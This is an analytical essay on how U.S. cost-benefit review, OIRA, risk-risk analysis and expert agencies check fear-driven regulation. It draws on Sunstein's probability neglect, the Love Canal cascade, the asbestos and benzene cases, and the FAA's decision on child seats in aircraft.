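# Cost-benefit review and expert agencies as checks on fear-driven regulation

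## How fear enters law and how American rules are reviewed

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up a policy's expected gains and losses, in money where possible, to see whether the gains are larger. Since 1981 American presidents have required federal agencies to do this analysis for their most important regulations and to send it, with the draft rule, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House budget office. One purpose of this review is to check regulation that rests on fear. After a plane crash, a chemical leak or a terrorist attack, voters want protection and officials want to supply it, and neither may consider how likely another such event is. People disagree about whether the check works, and what harm it does when the feared disaster is rare but possible, on subjects from toxic waste and air travel to advanced AI.

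### Two mistakes about risk

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argued that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little attention to how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. In his example, a person pays $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. This is far more than the average loss of 90 cents, but economists can explain it as risk aversion. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $900, they are neglecting probability, because the payment is the same even though the risk is a hundred times smaller. Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often change behavior, and claims only that they change it much less than standard theory predicts when emotions run high.

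The availability heuristic is a separate error, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. People judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. After an earthquake, the share of residents with earthquake insurance jumps, then falls steadily as the memory fades.

Availability makes an event seem likelier, while probability neglect makes its likelihood matter less. Expected harm is probability multiplied by damage; availability inflates the probability, and neglect stops people from multiplying by it. One way to tell the two apart is to give people the correct number. Someone whom availability has misled should calm down on hearing it, and someone who neglects probability will not. Sunstein describes travelers who grant, after a crash, that the statistical risk of flying is tiny and take the train anyway, in part to spare themselves the anxiety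 of the flight. (Avoiding a few hours of dread is arguably a sensible purchase, so the phenomenon is harder to measure than to define.)

A disaster usually triggers both errors at once, but both can also lead to too little protection. People may treat a risk that does not frighten them as if it were zero, and hazards that nobody remembers get weak controls. Sunstein also allows that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability.

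His main worry is how probability neglect affects the demand for law. Frightened voters ask for action, officials may neglect probability too, and politicians can exploit this neglect for good or selfish ends. Better information may be enough to counter the availability heuristic, but to counter probability neglect, government needs a procedure that factors the probability of harm into decisions even when people disregard it. Regulatory review is supposed to be that procedure.

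### The path of a federal safety rule

President Reagan set up OIRA review in 1981 with Executive Order 12291. Pildes and Sunstein (1995) recount in *Reinventing the Regulatory State* that supporters of the review hoped central control would curb several failings of regulation, including "draconian responses to sensationalist anecdotes". President Clinton replaced Reagan's orders in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept the core of the system and still governs.

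A rule starts with a statute in which Congress gives an agency power over a class of hazards and sets the standard the agency must meet. Some statutes require proof of a significant risk, and some require the agency to weigh costs and benefits. A few forbid it to consider cost, as the Supreme Court held for national air quality standards in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The agency then lists its planned rule on a public agenda. This listing used to be close to a formality, but under President Trump's Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an agency may not issue a rule that is missing from the agenda unless the law requires otherwise or the budget director approves in writing.

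Next the agency writes its analysis. "Economically significant" rules require the full version, a regulatory impact analysis. *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), defines these rules as those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or with a material adverse effect on such things as jobs, the environment or public health. Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to compare the alternatives, including no regulation, to count effects that are hard to measure, and to choose the option with the largest net benefits "unless a statute requires another regulatory approach". Dudley (2025), a former head of OIRA, stresses in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* that the analysis informs the decision but does not determine it.

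People have long disagreed about which rules should be subject to review. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023 through Executive Order 14094, which President Trump has since revoked, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. Graham and Noe (2026) reconsider where to set the threshold and when an agency should have to perform an analysis at all.

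The draft rule and its analysis then go to OIRA, whose staff circulate them to other departments, press the agency for changes, and can send the rule back. OIRA generally has up to 90 days, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026), though officials can shorten or extend the period, and interested parties may ask for a meeting during the review. Deregulatory actions now move faster. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) describes a presumptive 28-day limit for those that need a factual record.

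People have disagreed from the beginning about how much delay review causes. Pildes and Sunstein cite two sources from 1986. A federal court found an average delay of 91 days for environmental rules with statutory deadlines, while an article by two former heads of OIRA put the average for all reviews at 16 days. Both figures may be right, since most submissions are routine, unlike contested environmental rules.

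Once OIRA clears the proposal, the agency publishes it and takes written public comments, usually for at least 30 days. It answers the significant comments, revises the rule and the analysis, and sends both to OIRA for a final review before publication.

Opponents can then sue. Judges ask whether the agency stayed within its statute and gave reasons that fit the evidence, and the probability of harm has sometimes decided the case. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on benzene because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not shown a significant risk. The lead opinion called a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, and contrasted it with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapors. In *Corrosion Proof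 Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an appeals court struck down a ban on most asbestos products because the costs were out of proportion to the benefits. Sunstein sees such decisions as an early legal remedy for probability neglect, though he calls the relevant law embryonic.

### What skips the path

Statutes go through none of this review, and they are the most direct way for fear to become law. Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which created the Transportation Security Administration, about ten weeks after September 11, 2001. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost the Treasury and what burdens they put on states and businesses, but nobody has to estimate how many lives a bill would save or compare that gain with its cost. When Congress orders a specific measure, the agency can later analyze the consequences but cannot reverse the decision.

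The president's own orders and proclamations also escape this process, as do state laws. Many agency actions skip at least one stage of it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules, exempts two groups of rules from public comment: those on military and foreign affairs functions, and those on loans, grants, benefits and contracts. The Small Business Administration took comments on rules in the second group anyway for five decades, but stopped on August 31, 2026, as Mondaq's *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice And Comment Procedures* (2026) reports. An agency with "good cause" may also issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, and this may be the exception agencies are most tempted to use after a frightening event.

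Independent commissions, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, were long exempt from OIRA review. President Trump narrowed this large gap in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which brought them under review. That April, OIRA's acting administrator, Clark (2025), issued instructions to the commissions in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*.

Individual departments add their own requirements. Procedures that the Department of Transportation adopted in April 2026 require, for every rulemaking, either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned determination that the expected impact or the safety need makes one unwarranted, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). The exception for safety need is sensible in an emergency, but a frightened public would also cite safety as a reason to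 skip the analysis.

### Pricing a small risk

Analysts compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the dollar amount assigned to preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk, often by studying how much extra employers must pay workers to take slightly more dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL would be $14.2 million. Because the VSL is based on what many people would pay to reduce small risks, it is not meant to represent the worth of a particular person.

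The $14.2 million figure comes from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, and is the current value for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase since then reflects changes in prices and real incomes under the same method. Agencies do not all use the same figure, and their choices can be contentious. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double the adult value for children, and in its Federal Register notice (2026) it quotes the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that the approach had "no sound rationale".

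For a rule whose only benefit is fewer deaths, the basic formula is:

Net benefit = (reduction in each person's risk × number of people exposed × VSL) − cost

Suppose a hypothetical rule costs $300 million a year and removes a yearly death risk of 1 in 1,000,000 for 30 million people. It would avoid 30 deaths a year. At $14.2 million each, those are worth $426 million, so the rule would pass with $126 million to spare. If the risk were instead 1 in 10,000,000, the rule would avoid three deaths a year, worth $42.6 million, and fail by more than $257 million. It would break even at a risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

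The rule costs each person $10, and the protection is worth $14.20 in the first case and $1.42 in the second. People who neglect probability will pay the $10 just as willingly in both cases, because they picture the same death. The formula makes the tenfold difference clear, if analysts can estimate the risk to within a factor of ten. They can usually do that for car accidents, but they may have no data to base an estimate on for an event that has never happened.

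Under Executive Order 14192, an agency that proposes a new rule must do more than pass this test. It must also name at least ten existing rules for repeal and stay within an annual limit on added regulatory cost. The limit applies only to costs, so a rule with $126 million in net benefits can still exceed it. President Trump exempted rules with a military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration function. These exemptions cover much of what a government does after an attack.

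### Circular A-4

The formula leaves analysts many choices, such as whose benefits to count and how to value effects that occur decades later. Circular A-4 is the White House guidance on these choices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, issued it on September 17, 2003, building on guidelines from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations.

The Biden administration published a draft revision in April 2023 and the final text that November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the final text adopted a default discount rate of 2 percent and kept the draft's recommendations to weight benefits and costs according to who receives them and to take a global point of view. The 2003 text has standard rates of 3 and 7 percent. The difference is large for distant harms. A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2 percent,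 $228,000 at 3 percent and $34,000 at 7 percent. The revision also changed the advice on catastrophic risk. Dudley welcomed some of the updates but objected that others seemed designed to steer results toward the administration's preferences.

Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February 2025. OMB does not seem to have issued a new edition in 2026. Cordes (2026), who peer-reviewed the draft revision, calls the circular a durable framework across six presidential administrations. That is a fair description of the 2003 text, but it overstates the durability of the 2023 revision, which lasted fifteen months.

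Legally, the circular is guidance. The Office of Management and Budget bases it on Executive Order 12866 and the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000. Agencies follow it as an instruction from within the executive branch. A president can replace it without Congress, and private parties cannot sue to enforce it. It can still matter in court indirectly. A federal appeals court said in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012) that when an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis to justify a rule, a serious flaw in that analysis can make the rule unreasonable.

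### Three positions

Sunstein and others who share his view hold that cost-benefit review, risk-risk analysis (comparing the risk a rule reduces with the risks it creates) and delegation to technical agencies correct the errors that fear introduces into law. Critics argue that these methods give too little weight to rare catastrophes, because harms with no track record and no agreed probability tend to be left out of the calculation. Others accept cost-benefit analysis but argue that governments have never fully applied it, since even a small chance of an enormous number of deaths, valued at the ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL), would justify spending far more on prevention than they do now.

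## The case for cost-benefit review as a correction to fear

Sunstein expects cost-benefit review to keep the public's probability neglect out of regulation, because an agency cannot calculate a rule's benefits without first estimating how often the harm would occur. The agency must make this estimate even when people are afraid.

### How a scare spreads

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how fear spreads to enough people to produce a law. Most people have no first-hand knowledge of pesticides or buried waste, so they judge the danger by what others seem to believe, and each new believer makes the belief look better supported. Other people have doubts but keep quiet or join in because they would lose friends or standing by dissenting. Kuran and Sunstein call the first process an informational cascade and the second a reputational cascade. An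 availability cascade combines the two, usually after a striking event. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind, and the more likely the danger seems. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this try to start cascades on purpose.

A cascade can form among sensible people, since it is reasonable to learn from others when information is scarce and to care about one's reputation. But the resulting view can be badly wrong, and it can last because anyone who comes to doubt it will suffer for saying so and will probably change nothing. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that if 80 percent of Americans publicly support cleaning up a waste site, officials cannot infer that even a majority would be pleased to see it done.

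Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a canal where the Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding but did not consider it threatening. Local newspapers nevertheless printed alarming stories. A resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door, organized the homeowners and eventually appeared on national television. Health officials cited studies that showed no sign of leukemia but did not explain the figures, which "had no meaning" for the residents.

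In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. EPA's peer reviewers had not yet examined the study, and scientists later rejected it. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. An expert panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but it had no visible influence on what followed, including the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites.

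Kuran and Sunstein tell this story mainly from Gibbs's own books and from one by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who was skeptical of many environmental alarms. The story illustrates their theory well, but they chose it for that reason, so it is weak evidence of how often cascades mislead. They also say that many cascades do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, and they give the struggle for black civil rights as one example. Officials therefore can't judge whether a belief is true from how fast it spreads, and need some other way to find out.

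### What the experiments found

The best-known evidence that emotion makes people neglect probability is a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment with some chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median payment was $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance, close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. When it was a brief, painful electric shock, the median payments were $7 and $10. People would pay far too much to avoid a small chance of a shock, relative to what they would pay to avoid a near-certain one.

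The difficulty of putting a price on pain could also explain the result, without any role for fear. Respondents can multiply the $20 penalty by its probability, but they have to invent a price for the shock, and they may not then adjust that price for the probability. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need two outcomes without a price, only one of them frightening.

Sunstein came closer to this with a survey of 83 law students at the University of Chicago. Each student stated the most he or she would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the questionnaire either just mentioned cancer or described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful". Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a repeat of the survey with 67 students at Harvard Law School.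 The mean payments were:

| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Larger payment ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71.25 | $194.44 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $132.95 | $241.30 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59.21 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

Standard theory predicts a ratio of at least ten, and every group's ratio was far lower. Part of the shortfall may come from the form, whose highest option was "$800 or more". In theory, a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk should pay about $1,000 to remove the larger one, but the form had no way to record that exact amount.

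The evidence about emotion in particular is weaker. At Chicago, the tenfold rise in risk increased the mean payment by 173 percent with the plain description and by 81 percent with the vivid one, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. In dollars the increases were nearly the same, at $123 and $108. The vivid description seems to have raised what people would pay at both levels of risk, rather than making them ignore the level. The Harvard results fit the theory better, but each group had only 13 to 20 people, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein do not report a test of whether the two increases differed. They say that students given the vivid description would pay more to remove the smaller risk than the larger one. That is true of the medians ($200 against $100), but the mean was higher for the larger risk.

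The Harvard survey is also not an independent check, since Sunstein was involved in both. Neither is a revised version of the shock experiment, in which Zeckhauser and Sunstein found no significant difference between payments to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and payments to avoid a certain one. An outside team, the Many Labs 2 project, did repeat a companion experiment from the 2001 paper, in which people chose between cash and a kiss from a film star. It ran the experiment in many laboratories and reported in 2018 that the original effect did not appear.

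Much better evidence supports the broader claim that people respond weakly to differences among small probabilities, whether or not they are frightened. Sunstein cites a finding by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues that people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of these risks, and a small probability is hard to judge alone. But people in a study by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues could compare risks side by side, and they would still pay only 20 percent more to cut the risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

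Explaining small numbers better seems to help only partly when people are angry. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, with reactions to radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into basements. Outrage affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

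These findings are also a problem for cost-benefit analysis, because the value of a statistical life is based on payments of this kind. If payments barely rise with the risk, the value depends on which risk the researcher asks about. Responses to the plain version of the Chicago survey imply that avoiding one case of cancer is worth $71 million at the smaller risk and $19 million at the larger. Studies of wages may avoid the problem, since some workers notice the differences and employers have to compete for them. Sunstein thinks markets probably reduce neglect in this way, but he found no clear data on whether wages distinguish a risk of 4 in 100,000 from one of 7 in 100,000. The value that analysts use to correct the public's insensitivity to probability may therefore reflect some of the same insensitivity.

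### Institutions that could resist a scare

OIRA does not review statutes, and Kuran and Sunstein consider Congress especially vulnerable to cascades. Its members need votes, each committee deals with its own subject, and few politicians will say in public how much money a life-saving measure is worth. Kuran and Sunstein propose a congressional committee on risk regulation with authority over both statutes and appropriations. It would rank risks, publicize cases in which money is spent on the wrong risks, and initiate legislation to correct them. Its hearings would take time, so that Congress could act after the panic had passed. They expect many lobbies to press the committee but hope that published rankings would lead the lobbies to oppose one another. Congress has not created such a committee.

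They would also set up a website called the Risk Information Site, preferably run by a private body similar to *Consumer Reports*. A reader who had just seen a frightening news story could look up the probability of harm, or a range where scientists disagree, and click through to more technical detail. Parties to a dispute could post their evidence and rebut each other. The site would also publish anonymous polls beside polls that name the respondents, to reveal doubts that people hide.

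In a later article, Sunstein casts doubt on this idea. He cites studies in which people became more worried after discussing an unlikely risk, even when most of what they heard was reassuring, because the discussion made the harm easier to picture. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, people who received two conflicting estimates gave more weight to the alarming one, whether it came from government or industry. A website that posts both sides of every controversy could also make people more worried. Sunstein suggests that the best way to calm people may be to change the subject and let time pass.

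That leaves institutions that can act correctly while the public is still afraid. Kuran and Sunstein want outside scientists to review the evidence behind a rule, perhaps anonymously, since scientists also worry about their reputations. They want OIRA to have authority over priorities as well as individual rules, and to investigate when its own experts doubt a spreading belief. They would accept Justice Stephen Breyer's proposal for a separate group of risk managers in OIRA's place, though they give more weight than he does to public values missing from a ranking by deaths.

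OIRA would also have to push for protection where people are too calm. One person can sensibly ignore a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die. According to the 1999 article, cost-benefit analysis amply justified removing lead from gasoline but gave mixed results for eliminating asbestos. Knowing whether OIRA has improved rules in both directions would require evidence from its record, which the psychology does not provide.

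The calculation also carries a political risk. Sunstein reports Viscusi's finding that jurors punish companies for doing a careful cost-benefit analysis, and award higher punitive damages when the company put a higher value on life. Voters may react the same way to an official who published the figures before a disaster. An agency that expects this reaction has a reason to hide the probabilities, or to approve the rule whatever they are, unless the law requires a cost-benefit analysis.

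### Probabilities in court

Judges have sometimes forced agencies to quantify risk. In the benzene case of 1980, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) argued that it needed to show only that benzene causes cancer, without estimating how many workers would get cancer at a given exposure. The Supreme Court's lead opinion rejected this argument and told OSHA to quantify the risk. But the opinion's two benchmarks for significance, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, are a million-fold apart. OSHA later narrowed the gap somewhat by calling a risk of 1.64 in 1,000 significant and saying that 0.6 in 100,000 might be approaching a level it could regard as safe. EPA's programs accepted risks anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Nobody had settled how agencies should use the probabilities that courts made them estimate.

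The Supreme Court also let agencies stop analyzing the worst case in environmental impact statements. Agencies once had to describe the worst case and estimate its probability, but the Reagan administration changed the rule to require them to consider unlikely harms only where credible evidence supports them. The Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a development that might have devastated a mule deer herd. Sunstein sees the change as a reasonable precaution against probability neglect, but he also thinks environmental groups acted rationally in opposing it, since a vivid worst case wins public attention.

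The asbestos case of 1991, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, went further, because the Toxic Substances Control Act then required EPA to weigh costs against benefits. The appeals court took the agency's own figures and looked at the ban one product at a time:

| Asbestos product | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
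| Coatings | 3.33 | $14–54 million |

At these prices the ban on shingles is very hard to defend, but the ban as a whole looks more reasonable. EPA had estimated that it would prevent 148 to 202 deaths, depending on whether one discounts future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per death avoided. The court's product-by-product method exposed waste, but its decision also threw out most of the restrictions that kept the average cost per death avoided low. Congress changed the law in 2016. EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, and it considers cost only when choosing how to regulate.

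### The dispute over cost per life saved

Supporters of review often argue that such waste is typical. Kuran and Sunstein note that rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 per life saved, while rules on some carcinogens cost well over $10 million. They attribute part of the gap to cascades that draw attention to trivial risks. They also cite an estimate from Tammy Tengs's doctoral thesis that the government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost, or save as many as it does now for as much as $31 billion less.

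Comparisons of this kind go back to a table of federal rules that John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published in 1986. Tengs and colleagues compiled a much larger collection of about 500 ways of saving lives in 1995, and found that controls on toxic substances generally cost far more per year of life saved than medical treatment did.

The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling criticized Morrall's table in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), an article that Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote but do not answer. She objected that several of the most expensive rules in the table had never taken effect. For many others, Morrall had replaced the agency's risk estimate with a lower one of his own. He had also discounted future lives at 10 percent a year, which matters a great deal for cancer because it may appear decades after exposure. At that rate, a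 death avoided in 20 years counts as about 0.15 of a death avoided today, so a rule that costs $1.5 million per life comes out at $10 million. With the agencies' own estimates and no discounting, most of the extreme figures fall sharply. Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman later criticized the 60,000-lives estimate because most of the environmental measures in its underlying data had never been adopted, so the government could save nothing by dropping them.

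Morrall replied in 2003 with an updated table limited to final rules, and he still found enormous differences in cost per life saved. Defenders of discounting add that discounting money but not lives leads to absurd results. A program could always save more lives by investing its budget for another year first, so it would never start.

Heinzerling is right that the original table cannot show how much money the government wastes. When an agency or OIRA stopped a costly rule, the public never paid for it, and the decision is evidence that rules were being checked. The 10 percent discount rate is also far above anything in current guidance. But her objections do not eliminate the spread among rules that did take effect, and the asbestos figures, which do not depend on Morrall's work, show a similar spread within a single rule.

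The spread does not show that fear caused it, though. Some statutes require agencies to reduce a hazard as far as industry can manage, and an agency that obeys such a statute will issue expensive rules even when the public is calm. A table of costs per life saved cannot show whether the rules with the worst returns followed the biggest scares, which is the evidence needed to blame cascades.

### Fear as a harm

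In Sunstein's version of the argument, government should still take account of some fears that the facts do not support, because people who believe their water is poisoned suffer a real loss even if the water is clean. Fear also changes behavior at great expense, as when the scare over mad cow disease cost several billion dollars. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening, which often fails to find weapons in tests, to mounted police at night. A squad car may catch more criminals, but people feel safer when they hear the horses, and that feeling has value. In a financial crisis, fear can be the main danger because frightened people sell their assets.

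Sunstein thinks government should first try to calm fear by giving people information. If that fails, he would accept cheap measures whose main benefit is to calm people, and he treats a strong political movement as a sign that the fear is serious enough to address. He also warns that regulation can increase fear. For example, people may reason that the government would not label genetically modified food if it were harmless. In 2002 he thought nobody had seriously worked on how to put a price on fear. The legal scholar Matthew Adler argued in *Fear Assessment* (2004) that agencies should measure the fear and anxiety a hazard causes, price them, and include them in cost-benefit analysis like any other harm.

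Counting fear in a cost-benefit analysis can change the result. The hypothetical $300 million rule failed by about $257 million when the risk was 1 in 10,000,000. It would pass if each of the 30 million people it protects also gained peace of mind worth $8.60 a year. People who neglect probability would probably pay that much. An agency that followed Adler without Sunstein's restrictions could approve much of what a frightened public had demanded, with a cost-benefit analysis to support it.

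Using only cheap measures, and only after information has failed to calm people, limits this problem but doesn't solve it. Sunstein doubts that anyone would become more fearful in order to get a rule. That is plausible for ordinary citizens, but the activists and companies that start cascades have an incentive to frighten others. If agencies count fear as a harm, a campaign that frightens more people raises the measured benefits of the rule its organizers want.

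## Risk-risk analysis and the dangers that safety rules create

A safety rule can reduce one danger and create another. Risk-risk analysis compares the two. The best-known account of the method is Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies from medicine and environmental law. The risk a rule is meant to reduce is the target risk, and the risks it creates or increases are countervailing risks. They come in four kinds, depending on what the new harm is and who suffers it:

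| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Pesticide bans can lead to a risk offset. In the 1980s American regulators acted against EDB, a fumigant suspected of causing cancer. Whipple (1985) reported in *Redistributing Risk* that the leading alternatives might be no safer and had been studied less, so people eating the treated food could have exchanged one cancer risk for another. Clozapine is an example of risk substitution because it relieves schizophrenia but can destroy the patient's white blood cells. A tall smokestack transfers risk from the plant's neighbors to towns downwind. Cleaning up toxic waste can transform risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that one Superfund site may need thousands of hours of work with heavy machinery, so workers face a risk of fatal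 accidents in order to reduce the neighbors' cancer risk, perhaps only slightly.

An analyst compares the risk a rule reduces with the risk it creates, considering the probability and severity of each, the number of people exposed and the strength of the evidence. The analyst then looks for an option that lowers both risks. Regular blood tests, for example, let patients keep taking clozapine at lower risk. The comparison also applies to waiting, because a regulator that delays a drug or an AI system leaves people exposed to any harm the drug or system would have prevented.

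Risk-risk analysis is a good answer to probability neglect because it gives frightened people a second bad outcome to think about. If both outcomes are deaths, people can't choose between them by severity and have to ask which is more likely. They also don't have to put a price on a life. But the method works only if someone notices the second risk, and people who oppose a rule for other reasons have an incentive to exaggerate that risk. Whipple worried about such trade-offs but conceded that nobody knew how common they were and that many, if not most, safety measures caused no conspicuous shift in risk.

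### Child seats on aircraft

On July 19, 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost its hydraulic controls after an engine failure and crashed while landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people aboard, 111 died. Four small children were traveling on adults' laps, and two of the parents lost hold of their children in the crash. Another passenger went back into the burning plane and rescued one of those two children, but the other died from the smoke.

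The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, called for mandatory child seats. Representative Jim Lightfoot of Iowa proposed a law to require them. Jan Brown-Lohr, who was the chief flight attendant on the plane, testified at the hearing recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1309, Child Safety Restraint Systems Requirement on Commercial Aircraft* (1996).

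The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees that a baby is safer in a child seat, but it has let parents hold children under two because it expects that requiring seats would cause more deaths than it would prevent. Some parents would drive rather than buy another ticket, and driving is more dangerous. The agency has not always taken this view. An early Cato Institute paper against Lightfoot's proposal to require the seats listed the FAA among the supporters. In 1995 the FAA told Congress that a requirement would prevent at most five deaths in the air over ten years and cause a net increase of 82 deaths. It later planned to require the seats, then dropped the plan in 2005.

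While that plan was pending, Newman, Johnston and Grossman calculated how many families would have to switch to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented (*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, 2003). They estimated that children under two board planes 6.5 million times a year. At the average death rate for 1982 to 2001, about 1.8 of these children would die each year. Only 30 percent of deaths occurred in crashes with survivors, where a child seat might help, which leaves 0.54 deaths a year. They assumed that in such a crash, a child in a child seat has half the average passenger's risk of dying, and a child on a lap has 1.25 times the average. Multiplying 0.54 by the difference gives about 0.4 deaths avoided a year. Their other assumptions gave results from 0.05 to 1.6.

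They then assumed that each flight a family gave up would add 300 miles of driving. The family would also avoid the risk of the flight, which they found equal to about 135 miles by car. Parents of small children tend to drive carefully, so they set the risk per mile at 0.3 times the average, before allowing for the number of people in the car. The break-even share depends heavily on these assumptions:

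| Assumption | Share of families switching at which the rule begins to cost lives |
|---|---|
| Base case | 5.4% |
| 200 miles of driving for each flight | About 13% |
| Driving risk 0.2 times the average | About 12% |
| Driving risk equal to the average | About 1% |

In the base case, if 10 percent of families switched, the rule would cause about 0.3 more deaths a year than it prevented. If 20 percent switched, as the FAA estimated in 1995, the net increase would be about 1.1. Newman and colleagues did not estimate how many families would switch, so they left open whether the rule would cause a net increase in deaths.

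The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs Related to Requiring the Use of Child Restraint Systems* (2011) estimated that the requirement would raise an average family's fares by 45 percent. The FAA assumed that 14 percent of families would drive instead, including a third of those on trips under 500 miles and smaller shares on longer trips. They would drive 6.4 billion miles over ten years, and at 11.3 deaths per billion miles, 72 more people would die on the roads. The FAA expected the seats to save at most one baby in 10 to 15 years, since they would have prevented only three deaths since 1980 and none since 1994.

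The 14 percent is a guess. The FAA based its assumption for short trips on the 95 percent of all travelers who already drive those distances, but this is poor evidence of how families who now fly would respond to a higher fare. The FAA also seems to have misread Newman and colleagues, whom it cited when it multiplied the road risk by 0.53 to allow for careful parents. In their article, 0.53 is the adjustment for rural interstates, whose lower risk the FAA had already counted. Using their adjustments for age and sobriety instead would reduce the 72 deaths to about 57.

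The FAA's conclusion holds despite both problems because flying had become so safe. If 14 percent of families switching to driving would cause 72 deaths and the seats would save one life, the rule would cause as many deaths as it prevents if only 0.2 percent switched. Seats could save several babies in a single bad crash, but saving even five lives over ten years would raise that share only to 1 percent.

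The NTSB rejected the whole approach. Its staff argued that nobody had good data on how many families would switch to driving. They also objected that passengers must stow a bag of a baby's size and weight but may hold the baby. The NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) looked instead at years when flying had declined. Between 2000 and 2002 the number of air passengers fell by 8.3 percent, yet road deaths among children under five fell from 539 to 472. This comparison is too crude to settle the matter, because the FAA's 2011 forecast amounts to only about seven extra road deaths a year among people of all ages. That is too few to detect in national totals that change by hundreds for other reasons. The staff credited better use of car seats for much of the decline in child deaths.

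The rule also fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Newman and colleagues estimated that it would cost $1.28 billion per death prevented, assuming a round trip costs $200 per child and no families switch to cars. The FAA could have relied on that figure alone, but it is much easier to tell grieving parents that a rule would cause more deaths than that it would cost too much. The people who would die because of the rule are also harder to picture. Bishai (2003), in an editorial published with the study, contrasted identifiable air tragedies with a greater number of predictable car crashes. If a family died on the highway, news reports would probably never attribute the deaths to an airline rule.

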